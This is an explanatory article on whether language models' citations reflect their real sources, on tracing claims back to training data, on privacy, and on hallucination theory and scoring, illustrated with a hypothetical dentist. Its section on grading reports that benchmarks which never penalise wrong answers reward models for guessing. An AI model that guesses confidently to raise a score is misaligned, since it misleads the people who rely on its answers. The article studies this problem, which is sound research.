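The decision depended heavily on matching a name. An early layer processes "Uganda" in the document, and the result passes to the word "Uganda" in the question. Although the question is identical in both runs, copying the internal values at that one word from one run to the other was enough to restore or break the citation. Attention heads and other components in later layers add to this effect, and disrupting one of the middle heads removed more than 60% of it.

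van Dort and Heuss had expected the answer word, "Kampala", to be central, because a faithful citation should depend on how the model arrived at its answer. The values at that word played a part but were not among the most decisive. The researchers conclude that a model can generate a citation through a process that runs alongside answering. That is plausible, but they did not trace how the model produced the answer, so the two processes may overlap more than they suggest. The irrelevant sentences also appear to have concerned other subjects, which would make checking the name a sensible way to tell the documents apart. A harder test would use a sentence about Uganda's currency.

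They then strengthened or weakened the components they had found:

- **Missing citations:** multiplying the output of the components that favour citing by 1.2 restored more than 90% of citations that the model should have given.
- **Spurious citations:** multiplying the output of the components that citing depends on by 0.6 suppressed 9 of 13 citations to irrelevant documents, with a small loss of accuracy.
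- **Several documents:** on 6,808 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining documents, multiplying by 1.2 raised the share of answers that cited exactly the right documents from 0.001 to 0.024.

The last result is a more than twentyfold improvement, but nearly 98% of answers still lack the right citations. In some of these failures, the model only got the format wrong, writing "from Document 1" instead of using brackets. Thirteen spurious citations are also too few to support a precise rate. The adjustments change when the model cites, but the researchers did not test whether the cited documents then had more influence on the answers.

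Name matching could be a serious problem for questions about people, but this is an inference, because van Dort and Heuss did not test namesakes. If a model cites a page largely because the name on it matches the name in the question, it could cite the board's order against the inland Ana Reyl as readily as a page about the coastal dentist the patient meant. It might also fail to cite a page about the right dentist because the page uses her maiden name. Researchers could test this with two documents that give the same name but different towns, to see whether the town affects which one the model cites.

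### Too little evidence, and too much influence

A model can also rely on several pages and cite only some of them. In *Citation Failure in LLMs*, Buchmann and Gurevych (2025) distinguish this failure from cases where the answer is wrong and no citation could support it. In one of their examples, the question is when a coup took place in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. One document identifies the capital as Kinshasa, and another reports a coup in Kinshasa on 28 March 2004. An answer that gives this date but cites only one of the documents is correct but incompletely sourced.

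Researchers gave 18 models questions with about 20 documents each and counted how many of the necessary documents the models cited when their answers were correct. When one document was enough, all models with at least 3 billion parameters cited it more than 95% of the time. On questions that required two to four documents, GPT-5.2 cited 87% of the necessary documents and Llama-3.3-70B only 49%. Models usually cited too few documents, and they tended to miss those from earlier steps in the reasoning, which do not contain the words of the answer.

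For claims about people, the document a model fails to cite may often be the one that shows who the person is. A patient might ask whether the dentist at a certain address has ever been suspended. One page links the address to Ana Reyl, and the board's order records the suspension. The order contains the answer, so the model is more likely to cite it and leave out the page with the address. The patient then cannot tell whether the order concerns her dentist. Buchmann and Gurevych did not study such questions, but the same pattern appeared in both of their multi-document sets.

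They improved the citations by combining the model's own choices with scores from search software and from attention-based methods, including AT2. The combination had the highest average score for all six models they tried. Having the relevant information already in the training data had mixed effects on citation quality for two sets of questions and improved it for a third, although they had expected it to make citations worse.

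Khurana and colleagues studied the opposite direction, in which a citation in the user's prompt changes the model's answer. Their AuthorityBench test contains 220,564 prompts that pair true or false claims with real or fabricated citations. The citations give an author, a publication and a year, but no text from the source. Adding a fabricated citation to a true claim raised the error rate in all seven models, with increases ranging from 3 points for DeepSeek V3.2 to 22 points for Llama 3.1 8B. The prestige of the supposed publication made almost no difference.

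Khurana and colleagues attribute this to authority pressure, but their results suggest suspicion of the citations instead. Llama 3.1 8B, GPT 5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, whose errors on true claims increased most, made fewer errors on false claims when a fabricated citation accompanied them. These models seem to have become more likely to reject any claim with a fabricated citation. That would often be reasonable, because half of the citations came from the wrong field, such as a medical journal for a legal claim. The judge model returned only a yes or no, so the error rates do not show whether a model denied a fact or objected to its source. For general knowledge, even the "real" citations were unrelated to the claims.

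Still, the results show that a citation can affect an answer without supplying any evidence. A user who asks whether Reyl was suspended "according to the *Gazette* (2019)" may get a different answer from one who leaves out the newspaper, even if the model has never seen the article. Such a citation would show a large influence in a removal test, so a faithful citation needs both influence and support.

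### Do readers need more than support?

Buchmann and Gurevych want models to cite relevant documents even for facts they can answer from memory, so that readers can verify the answers. Wallat and colleagues want citations to show where a claim came from, so they think a model that answers from memory should omit the citation or name "model memory" as the source.

Omitting the link seems wrong when a good page is available, because a patient would then have to search for the board's order herself. A system could satisfy both sides by keeping the link and labelling it as a page that agrees with the answer but was not its source.

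The argument for faithfulness is strongest when the claim is false. Suppose a model learned from a gossip thread that Reyl stole from patients, but it cites a blog post making the same accusation. If Reyl persuades the blogger to delete the post, the model's next answer may repeat the accusation and link to another page that makes it. Both links would pass a support check. But if she asks the company where the information came from, the cited post is the wrong answer.

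A model that starts with an answer and then searches for a matching page is also likely to pass over pages that contradict that answer, such as a later decision clearing Reyl. Even a careful reader who opens every link would see only the page that agrees. No experiment described here measures how often this happens.

Checking whether the cited source supports the claim should probably still come first. Audits suggest that about one link in three does not support its claim, while Abbas and colleagues traced at most 16% of testable claims to memory. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different systems and different kinds of questions. The 16% figure might also be higher for the large commercial models, which the researchers could not test.

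Systems also cannot yet reliably warn readers about unfaithful citations. In the experiments by Abbas and colleagues, at most 45% of the claims their detector flagged had come from the model's memory. If missing an unfaithful citation is *c* times as bad as a false alarm, flagging is worthwhile only when the share of correct flags exceeds 1/(1 + *c*). If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, which no model reached. If a miss is three times as bad, the threshold falls to 25%, and flagging reduced the weighted total of errors by 32% for Qwen2.5-14B, but by less than 8% for the other five models. A ratio of three to one seems modest for an accusation against a named person, since a false alarm only prompts the reader to check a sound source.

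## Tracing a claim back to the training data

When a model states from memory that the dental board suspended Ana Reyl, no document in its prompt produced the claim, so editing or removing those documents can't reveal where it came from. If the claim has a source, it is in the training text. Researchers mainly look for it by searching that text for passages that match the answer, or by estimating how much each training document influenced the answer. Others have tried to train models to name the documents they learned from.

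### Searching for matching text

OLMoTrace (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) is a search tool for OLMo, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes their training data. The tool searches the full training data of OLMo 2 32B, about 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

Reading that much text for every answer would take far too long. OLMoTrace relies instead on a suffix array, a list of every position in the training text, sorted alphabetically by the words that follow. If the entire training text were "the board suspended the dentist", the list would be:

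1. board suspended the dentist
2. dentist
3. suspended the dentist
4. the board suspended the dentist
5. the dentist

To look up "the board fined", the program finds where the phrase would belong in the list, between entries 3 and 4. The longest match always comes from one of these two neighbours, here "the board" from entry 4. Because the list is sorted, the program can halve the search range at every step, and about 40 steps are enough to search one of the index's 12 sections.

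OLMoTrace processes an answer in five steps:

1. It finds every stretch of the answer that appears word for word in the training text. A stretch can't run past the end of a sentence, break off inside a word, or lie within a longer match.
2. It keeps the most distinctive stretches, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer. It multiplies together the frequencies of a stretch's tokens and prefers the lowest products, which belong to long stretches with rare words.
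3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch, picking at random if there are more.
4. It merges overlapping stretches, and excerpts from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents with BM25, a standard formula that scores a document by the words it shares with a query and gives rare words more weight. The query is the user's prompt plus the model's answer.

On 98 conversations, with answers averaging 458 tokens, the first three steps took 4.46 seconds on average.

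A match shows that the words occur in the training text, not that they caused the answer. Liu and colleagues also warn against treating the matching documents as evidence for what the answer says. A judge model rated only 63% of the top-ranked documents as relevant to the conversation.

Suppose the model learned of a dentist's suspension from a news report that included the words "Dr Reyl lost her licence for six months that year", and it now writes "The state dental board suspended Ana Reyl in 2019". OLMoTrace would find no long word-for-word match in that report. It might highlight "The state dental board suspended" and show a story about another dentist.

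*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) illustrates the method with a short biography of the singer Celine Dion. One match ends with "Born on March 30, 1968, in" and the next begins with "Charlemagne, Quebec". Neither contains the claim that Dion was born in Charlemagne, and the two could come from different documents. A third match, "performing at a young age and gained", would fit almost any musician.

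Changed names make a source especially hard to trace. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code whose variable names differed from those in the original. Each new name broke a long match into short fragments that many documents shared, and the true source no longer ranked first. The search could likewise miss a report that refers to "the dentist" where the model writes "Ana Reyl".

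### Estimating influence

Influence functions do not depend on shared wording. They address a hypothetical question: if the training data had included one more copy of this document, how much more likely would the answer be? Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, give the formula as

influence(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

- **z** is the training document.
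- **θ** is the model's weights after training.
- **f(θ)** is the quantity of interest, such as the logarithm of the probability that the model gives this answer.
- **∇f(θ)** is the gradient of f, a list with one number per weight. Each number is the rate at which f rises as that weight increases.
- **L(z, θ)** is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the document's text, and **∇L(z, θ)** is its gradient.
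- **H** is the Hessian, a table of how the slope of the total training loss in each weight changes as every other weight changes. Its inverse, **H⁻¹**, converts the document's pull on the weights into the distance they would move, given the resistance of the rest of the training data.
- **ᵀ** turns the first list on its side, so that the formula multiplies matching entries and adds them up.

The minus sign is there because training moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss.

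In a model with a single weight, raising the weight might increase f at a rate of 2 and reduce the loss on the board's order at a rate of 3. If the Hessian is 6, the influence is −2 × 1/6 × (−3) = 1. In a training set of a million documents, one extra copy of the order counts for a millionth of the total, so it raises f by about 0.000001. The positive sign means that the order makes the answer more likely, and the size of the influence can be compared with that of other documents.

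The Hessian is a table with a row and a column for every weight. For the largest model that Grosse and colleagues studied, with 52 billion weights, it has about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, far too many to store, let alone invert. The formula also assumes that training ended at the exact minimum of the loss, which doesn't happen with large models. The researchers therefore used an approximation called EK-FAC. It treats the layers of the model as independent and builds each layer's part of the table from two much smaller tables, which a computer can invert separately.

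Grosse and colleagues found that influence was spread over many documents rather than concentrated in a few, and that it fell almost to zero when key phrases came in the reverse order. A document that mentions Reyl and then her suspension could influence the answer to "What happened to Ana Reyl?", while one that mentions the suspension first might have almost no effect.

Their results are significantly limited because they searched only a fraction of the training text, left out part of each model, and did not cover the later training that turns a model into a chatbot. They also acknowledge that influence functions are poor at predicting what would happen if somebody retrained the model, since the scores describe small changes around the finished weights.

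Searching a whole corpus requires comparing the gradient of the answer with the gradient of every document, and each gradient has billions of entries. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) presents TrackStar, a method that shrinks the gradients by random projection. It multiplies each gradient by a fixed table of random numbers, which reduces it to 65,536 entries while roughly preserving how similar any two gradients are. TrackStar computes and stores each document's shortened gradient once, so a new question requires only one new gradient and a quick comparison with each stored one.

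TrackStar also scales every gradient to the same length, because otherwise long, irrelevant documents with large gradients ranked highest. The researchers applied it to a model with 8 billion weights and all 365 million passages of its training text.

### Influential documents and supporting documents

Early work on fact tracing mixed up two aims. *TRAK* (2023), which introduced another influence method, defined the task as finding the training examples that cause a model to state a fact, but the benchmark it used gave credit for finding examples that express the fact. Chang and colleagues measured the two separately on 5,415 facts.

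To measure support, they checked whether any of the top ten passages stated the fact. To measure influence, they trained the finished model for one more step on a retrieved passage and recorded how much the probability of the right answer rose. They compared TrackStar with BM25 and with Gecko, a program that finds passages with similar meaning.

| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability |
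|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83 points |
| Gecko | 82.6% | 0.54 points |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11 points |

TrackStar was much better than ordinary keyword search at finding passages that change what the model says, but much worse at finding passages that state a fact. In a smaller collection of Wikipedia sentences, training on the sentences TrackStar chose raised the answer's probability by 0.90 points, compared with 0.52 for the sentences known to state each fact.

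The influence measure favours TrackStar, however. A gradient describes the effect of one small training step, so a method that ranks by gradients should predict that effect well. But it may miss the pages that taught the model a fact during the original training. If the model learned the fact early from a hundred pages, one more page will barely change the model, and all hundred will look unimportant. Chang and colleagues raise this possibility themselves, because supporting passages were rarer among the top results for the most common facts.

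In one of their examples, the model correctly said that a man called Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa. The most influential passage was a biography of Alemayehu G. Mariam, a professor in California, and the next was a comment on a song by Alemayehu Eshete. For the statement that Lars Johansson speaks Swedish, the most influential passage was about a Lars Johan Larsson, born in 1849. The model may have guessed the place and the language from the first names. Guessing this way often gives the right language, but guessing a criminal record this way could seriously harm the person.

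Some of the top passages may be mistakes by TrackStar. It ranked a podcast about comics and gaming first for the fact that Cadillac began in Detroit. The gap between influence and support also narrowed as models grew and trained for longer, so today's much larger models may rely more on documents that state the fact.

### Newer tests of fact tracing

BM25's lead depends partly on how researchers build the tests. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, objected that in earlier tests the question and its source shared too many words. They added a version with paraphrased text, and no method came first on all of their tasks. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, note that BM25 trails influence methods on DATE-LM but beats them on other benchmarks. Nobody could tell why BM25's results varied, because the tests differ in many ways.

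Yu and colleagues therefore built a benchmark in which they could change one thing at a time. They trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-4B, on invented facts that it could have learned only from their documents, such as a made-up function that always returns the same value. The method from *TRAK* recovered about 90% of the right documents when one document taught each fact, but under 10% when fifty did. EK-FAC fell from 70% to 45% over the same change. BM25 did well throughout because every invented function had a unique name.

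The researchers traced the failures to two causes. The first is the loss, which for a single word is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives that word. Its gradient equals (1 − *p*) times the gradient of the negative log-odds, −log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). If the model gives the word a probability of 99%, the loss gradient is a hundredth of the log-odds gradient, so the words the model has learned best have the least influence. The second cause is that the methods average over whole documents, so a few telling words have little effect on the result when there are hundreds of others.

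Both problems have simple remedies. In one setting, a basic gradient method found 1% of the right documents. Counting only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document raised this to 30%, switching to log-odds instead raised it to 35%, and doing both raised it to 100%. Across six methods, the combination added between 35 and 72 percentage points on average.

Yu and colleagues also tested log-odds on Wikipedia facts by removing the top-ranked documents and retraining the model. Accuracy on the facts dropped by 40% with log-odds, compared with 8% with the original *TRAK* scores. This is better evidence of causation than any ranking, because it shows that the model became less accurate without those documents.

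The results suggest that a rumour about a person copied to fifty websites would be hard to trace with influence methods, at least without these corrections. Keyword search should work well for a rare surname, which resembles a unique function name, but much less well for a common name like John Murphy. The benchmark covers only one-token answers, and the researchers advise caution about using such methods in practice.

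In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) came closer to questions about people. They wrote 3,537 fake encyclopedia articles, some about fictional people, and trained nine open models on them. For each article they also made decoys that kept the name, topic and style but removed or changed the facts needed for the answer. A tracing method received the model's answer and had to rank the documents.

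With plain questions, the best search baselines put a true source in the top ten results 55.7% of the time, and a ranking program trained for the task did so 77.2% of the time. With indirect questions, these rates fell to 12.0% and 17.7%. The averages across five styles of question were 37.3% and 52.2%. Real users often ask indirectly, for instance whether the dentist on a certain street is any good.

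The comparison probably overstates the trained program's advantage. Li and colleagues did not include BM25 among their eleven baselines, although it has been the strongest simple method elsewhere. They also trained their program on thousands of answers whose sources they already knew, and nobody has such a list for real training data. They describe a high rank as evidence that a document in the collection supports the answer, not as proof that the document caused it.

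### False claims that no document makes

Chang and colleagues also traced 1,592 of their model's wrong answers. For 28.5% of them, the ten top-ranked passages included one that stated the model's answer, and many of these answers were not really errors. For example, the model called Ricky Gervais an actor when the answer key had "comedian". Far more of the passages matched only partly, by sharing a name or mentioning one of the things in the question. Some of the false answers may have had a source that TrackStar didn't find, since it missed supporting passages for about half of true facts, but the pattern suggests that most were guesses.

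A model could make a false accusation even if every document in its training text is accurate. Suppose the text contains a licence register that lists Ana Reyl as a dentist, hundreds of news stories about dental boards suspending other dentists, and a court report about a fraudster called Reyl. The model could learn from these documents that names like this one, near the word "dentist", often precede "suspended", and then report a suspension that never happened. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes a similar 2025 proposal, in which a false answer appears when wrong associations outweigh the right ones.

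An influence method could list all these documents, but the list would not help Reyl much. Removing any one of them would hardly change the answer, and she could not ask their authors for a correction because none of them wrote anything false.

A claim may also come from text that the model wrote itself during training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a question several times, writing out its reasoning and a final answer each time. Training reinforces the attempts that end correctly, including any false statements in their reasoning. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) illustrates this with a model that correctly answers "Mount Everest" after reasoning that the mountain is in Arizona.

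Atmakuru and Goyal trained six open models on trivia and on questions about stories. They collected false statements from the reasoning behind correct answers and turned them into multiple-choice questions. After training on a false statement, the models chose it 4.83 percentage points more often. For false statements about questions outside the training set, the rise was 0.17 points. It made almost no difference whether the model had retracted the statement later in its reasoning.

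The effect is small, the questions were not specifically about people, and choosing a false statement from a list is easier than producing it unprompted. But if a model did pick up a false claim about Reyl this way, a search of the original training datasets would find nothing. The company could trace the claim only if it had saved the model's own attempts.

### What an empty search shows

Whether "no supporting document found" is informative depends on how likely the search was to find one if it existed. Suppose that, before the search, a supporting document is as likely to exist as not, and that the search would find an existing one with probability *r*. After an empty search, the probability that one exists is (1 − *r*)/(2 − *r*).

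BM25 found support for 84.5% of the facts in the study by Chang and colleagues. With that value of *r*, a search that finds nothing lowers the chance that the training data contains support for the claim from 50% to 13%, which is fairly reassuring. With the 12.0% from the indirect questions in *DataDignity*, the chance falls only to 47%, so we learn almost nothing from the search. These success rates come from particular tests and would differ for accusations against real people.

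The calculation also assumes that the search covers all of the model's training data. An index of the original web text that omits later fine-tuning data could miss the source. Word-for-word matching will also miss a source that makes the claim in different words or another language.

For a private person, it may work better to search for the name than for the claim. If "Reyl" appears nowhere in a complete training corpus, under any spelling, and the prompt contained nothing about her, the model must have invented the claim. If the name appears in 30 documents, someone can read them all and check whether any mentions a suspension. Reading every match would be impractical for a celebrity or for someone with a common name like John Murphy. None of the studies described here has tested this approach, but the kind of index behind OLMoTrace already supports it.

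Searching the training data could also clarify the case of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, whom ChatGPT falsely described as a murderer while getting his home town and number of sons right. Only OpenAI can do this search. If his name were absent from the training text, the true details would be lucky guesses. If it were present, the documents containing it might show whether the model had confused him with somebody in a crime report.

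### Who can run a trace

OLMoTrace can work with any model if the operator has all of its training data. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (Subramani, Ghate and Diab, 2026) points out that most modern models do not have open training data. Outsiders can trace OLMo's claims, but the results are little help in tracing claims by ChatGPT or Gemini, which learned from different text. If a page about Reyl is in a public web archive, a company could have trained on it, but finding the page there does not show that the company did so.

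Text search is cheap for a company that has the training data. OLMoTrace ran on a machine with 64 virtual processors, 256 gigabytes of memory and 40 terabytes of disk space, with a second machine as backup, and it needed no specialised AI chips. Companies that can afford to train a large model can afford this too, so cost doesn't justify not searching.

Influence methods need far more storage and computation. TrackStar's index took 87 terabytes for 365 million passages. At the same size per document, an index of OLMo's 3.2 billion documents would need about 750 terabytes. Computing the gradients would also take roughly as much computation as training on the whole text once more. The main experiments by Yu and colleagues used about 2,400 hours on AI chips, though they covered many methods and settings.

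Researchers are trying to reduce the computation this tracing requires. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) avoids computing a gradient for every document. It trains one version of the model slightly towards the answer and another slightly away from it, then compares how well the two versions predict each document. With software libraries such as *Bergson* (2026) and *dattri-LLM* (2026), researchers don't have to program the methods themselves, but they still need the model's weights and its training data.

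When somebody disputes a claim made by a closed model, only the company that may be at fault can trace it. The company could report that it found nothing without saying which datasets it had searched, and the person could not repeat the search. An independent auditor with access to the index would be more convincing. European law already gives people some right to information about the source of their data, but that right is hard to use if nobody else can check the company's answer.

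### The privacy cost of showing sources

A tool that lets Reyl see what the training text contains about her could let anyone else see it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that OLMoTrace may expose personal information. It shows an 80-token excerpt around each match, which users can expand to 500 tokens, and often gives the web address of the original page. The index may still contain the old version of an article that a newspaper corrected or deleted years ago.

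A searchable index of training text could reveal considerably more personal information than a model trained on the same text, because the index would return every item to a user who typed the right phrase. Subramani and colleagues searched the Pile, an older public collection of training text, and estimated that it contains 12.6 million email addresses and about 300,000 phone numbers. When they gave a model with 6.9 billion weights the text that came just before each of 483 confirmed items of personal information, it reproduced 13.6% of the items exactly.

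The researchers recommend filtering and anonymising training data. Masking phone numbers and email addresses would not interfere much with tracing, since few disputed claims are about those. Removing names would protect people better but make it impossible to find the documents about Reyl. A company could instead keep the index private and search it for people who prove their identity. It would then have to avoid sending one Ana Reyl the other's records.

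Some developers use differential privacy to limit what a model can learn from any single passage. During training, the software caps each passage's effect on the weights and adds random noise. A number called ε (epsilon) sets the limit, and smaller values mean stricter privacy. If the technique works as intended, no single document has much influence, so tracing a claim to one document becomes close to impossible.

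Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, found that language models trained with differential privacy make more false statements. When models wrote encyclopedia articles on scientific topics, the real articles supported 39.5% of the claims by VaultGemma, which Google trained with differential privacy, and 50.4% of those by a comparable ordinary model. In a separate test, a small model trained without noise learned invented facts that appeared once per pass through the data. With noise at ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass for the model to learn it, and at ε = 13 or below the model learned none of the facts.

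Neither experiment involved facts about real people, so the results apply to real people only by analogy. But a private person's details are the kind of rare fact that such a model would fail to learn, and Ramesh and colleagues found that the models made false statements where they lacked facts. Differential privacy might therefore stop a model from repeating Reyl's true disciplinary record but not from inventing a false one. The researchers did not test whether training a model to express uncertainty would prevent this.

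## Stated uncertainty: theory and tests on facts about people

A chatbot with no good source for a claim about Ana Reyl can still give a confidence level for the claim, or decline to make it. Either response is useful only if the model is calibrated.

Suppose a chatbot makes ten statements about dentists and gives each a confidence of 70%. If seven are true, the chatbot is calibrated. If only four are true, it is overconfident, and a patient who relied on the 70% figure would trust the statements too much.

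Calibration is a fairly weak requirement, though. A second chatbot might give 100% to five true statements and 40% to five others, two of which are true. It also gets seven out of ten right and is just as well calibrated, but its ratings show the patient which five to check. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) makes a similar point about a forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every day.

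An average can also hide differences between groups of people. Suppose a chatbot gives 70% confidence to ten claims about celebrities and gets nine right, then gives 70% to ten claims about private individuals and gets five right. It is perfectly calibrated over all twenty claims, but its confidence is much too high for those about private individuals.

### Why a base model gets birthdays wrong

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, none in the right season. Max Schrems complained to the Austrian regulator about the same kind of error.

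A birthday is an arbitrary fact, because nothing else about a person reveals it. Kalai and Vempala's theorem concerns how base models handle such facts. A base model has learned to predict text but has not yet had the further training that turns it into a chatbot. If it predicts text well, it will state false birthdays even when every document it learned from is correct. The argument runs roughly as follows:

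1. Some birthdays appear only once in the training text. Say that they make up 20% of all the birthday statements in it.
2. By an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, about 20% of further statements from the same kind of text would give birthdays that the training text lacks.
3. A model that matches its training text must therefore put about 20% of its probability on birthdays it has never seen.
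4. It has no way to pick the right ones. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so nearly all of that 20% goes to false statements.

Kalai and colleagues extended the theorem to cover questions and the answer "I don't know". With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

- **s** is the singleton rate, the number of questions that the training data answers exactly once, divided by N.
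- **N** is the number of training examples.
- **E** is the number of wrong answers a question has, 364 for a birthday. If questions differ, the smallest number counts.
- **δ** measures miscalibration and is usually small for a base model.

With a singleton rate of 20%, a billion examples and δ = 0, the error rate is at least 20% − 0.5% − 0.5%, or about 19%. With a million examples, the third term grows to 11.8%, and the guaranteed minimum falls below 8%. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated method whose error rate barely exceeds the singleton rate, which rules out a much higher minimum.

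The singleton rate is a share of statements, not people. If ten statements give Einstein's birthday six times, a senator's twice and two dentists' once each, the rate is 2/10, although two of the four people are singletons. The model may still get the dentists' birthdays right, since it may have memorised the single mention of each. The rate estimates how often questions will concern people whose birthdays never appeared in the training text, and most of the errors are about those people. So an average error rate of 20% would be little comfort to Reyl, because if her birthday isn't in the training text and the model names a date anyway, the date is almost certainly wrong.

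The 2025 paper derives this from a more general result about telling true statements from false ones. Any language model can be used as a classifier that counts a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues proved that the model's error rate when it writes is at least about twice the classifier's error rate on an even mix of valid statements and random errors. For facts with no pattern, the classifier is wrong nearly half the time, so the model's error rate can approach 100%.

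### What the theorem assumes

Kalai and Vempala assume that the training documents are independent draws from one unchanging source, that each contains at most one fact, and that none is false. The later version also assumes that each question has a single right answer, random and unrelated to the others, and that users ask the same mix of questions that appears in the training text. Real text breaks all of these assumptions. The researchers reply that errors in the training data would only raise the error rate, which seems right.

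The independence assumption matters more for people. A model can guess from the name Arve Hjalmar Holmen that the person is Norwegian, and such guesses are usually correct, so the minimum does not hold for facts that can be guessed from a name or region. It also fails for yes-or-no questions. "Has Ana Reyl been suspended?" has only one wrong answer, so E = 1, the second term becomes 2, and the formula gives no useful minimum. A separate theorem that does not use the singleton rate covers such questions. The singleton-rate theorem applies much better to the details of an accusation, such as the date of the suspension or the name of the patient who complained.

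Kalai and Vempala also argue that statistics do not force a model to invent references to publications. Authors list their papers on their own websites and several indexes list them again, so few real references appear only once. If that is right, fabricated sources must have some other cause, such as a model being too small to store every title.

### Why a chatbot can escape the bound

Kalai and Vempala deny that false statements are inevitable, though the title of their 2023 paper suggests they are. In their theorem, a base model is "calibrated" if it produces statements about as often as they occur in natural text. This differs from the usual sense, in which a model that gives a confidence of 70% is right 70% of the time. A chatbot that replies "I don't know" to every question about obscure people's birthdays is entirely honest, but it is far from calibrated in the theorem's sense because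 people rarely write such replies in natural text.

Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program with a fixed list of questions and answers, a calculator, and "I don't know" for everything else. It makes no factual errors, and the theorem does not constrain it because δ is large. The theorem also does not constrain a system that looks facts up, because its answers no longer depend on what the model learned in training. But a search for a private person will often find nothing, and the model must again either guess or abstain.

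### A scoring rule that rewards abstention

Kalai and colleagues blame the way researchers grade models for much of the guessing that survives later training. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks graded this way. The tenth gave partial credit for abstaining, though possibly less than for a fair answer with false details.

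They propose that each question state a confidence threshold, *t*. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model's answer has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is above zero when *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*. The term *pt* appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves *p* > *t*. So answering beats abstaining exactly when the model is more than *t* confident. For *t* = 0.9, a wrong answer costs 0.9/0.1 = 9 points:

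| Chance that the answer is right | Expected score, ordinary grading | Expected score, *t* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 365 (a random birthday) | 0.003 | −8.97 |
| 80% | 0.80 | −1.00 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.50 |

For *t* = 0.75 the formula gives a penalty of 3, although the paper says 2.

The mathematics doesn't determine the right value of *t*. Kalai and colleagues concede that the ideal penalty would reflect real harm, but that this is impractical because harm varies too much between uses. They would accept any threshold that the instructions state. For claims about people, the threshold should probably be high. If a false report of Reyl's suspension does 99 times as much harm as a true one does good, the chatbot should stay silent unless it is more than 99% confident.

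A summary of a talk by Vempala, also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, says that penalising errors would "eliminate hallucinations". That claim is too strong, because the penalty favours abstaining when a model's confidence is low but can't help when the model is confident and wrong.

### Biographies and PersonQA

FActScore is the best-known early test on people, and Chiang and Lee later adapted it to catch biographies that mix up people who share a name. Sewon Min and colleagues introduced it in 2023 and found that Wikipedia supported only 58% of the facts in ChatGPT's biographies, with lower accuracy for lesser-known people. The score leaves out people whose biographies a model declined to write, so a model could raise its score by declining the hard ones.

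OpenAI's PersonQA tests models on publicly available facts about people. When OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini in April 2025, their results drew a lot of attention because o3 gave wrong answers about twice as often as its predecessor, o1. The first two columns of figures come from the system card (OpenAI, 2025), the safety report released with the models, and the other two are calculated from them.

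| Model | Right | Wrong | Not answered | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 25% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 36% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 57% |

The card describes PersonQA as measuring accuracy on attempted answers, but the right and wrong shares would then add up to 100%, and they don't. They must be shares of all questions, and the remainder are presumably questions that the model declined. On this reading, most of the change from o1 to o3 came from answering more often. OpenAI gives a similar explanation, that o3 makes more claims overall and therefore more right and wrong ones. But the error rate among attempted answers also rose, from 25% to 36%, so answering more often doesn't explain the whole change.

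Whether o3 was worse therefore depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one earns (*t* = 0.5), o1 scores 0.47 − 0.16 = 0.31 and o3 scores 0.26. The newer model scores higher only if the penalty is less than about 0.7 points. At *t* = 0.9 all three models score below zero, so a program that always replied "I don't know" would beat them. This comparison is a little unfair to the models, since nobody had told them about a penalty.

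Willison (2025) doubted that the rise deserved so many headlines and noted that OpenAI seemed to have shared no further details of the test. Outsiders don't know who the people in PersonQA are, how famous they are, or whether any have namesakes.

### Fewer errors, or fewer answers?

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports results for SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions that Oumi also used, with web search switched off. The small model o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong. Its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and only 26% wrong. The two models had similar accuracy, but the newer one left 52% of the questions unanswered, compared with 1% for o4-mini.

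Wrong answers fell by about two-thirds as a share of questions asked, and from 76% to 54% as a share of answers given. Someone like Reyl, who wants as few false statements about her in circulation as possible, should care mostly about the first figure. A patient reading an answer needs the second, which was still more than half.

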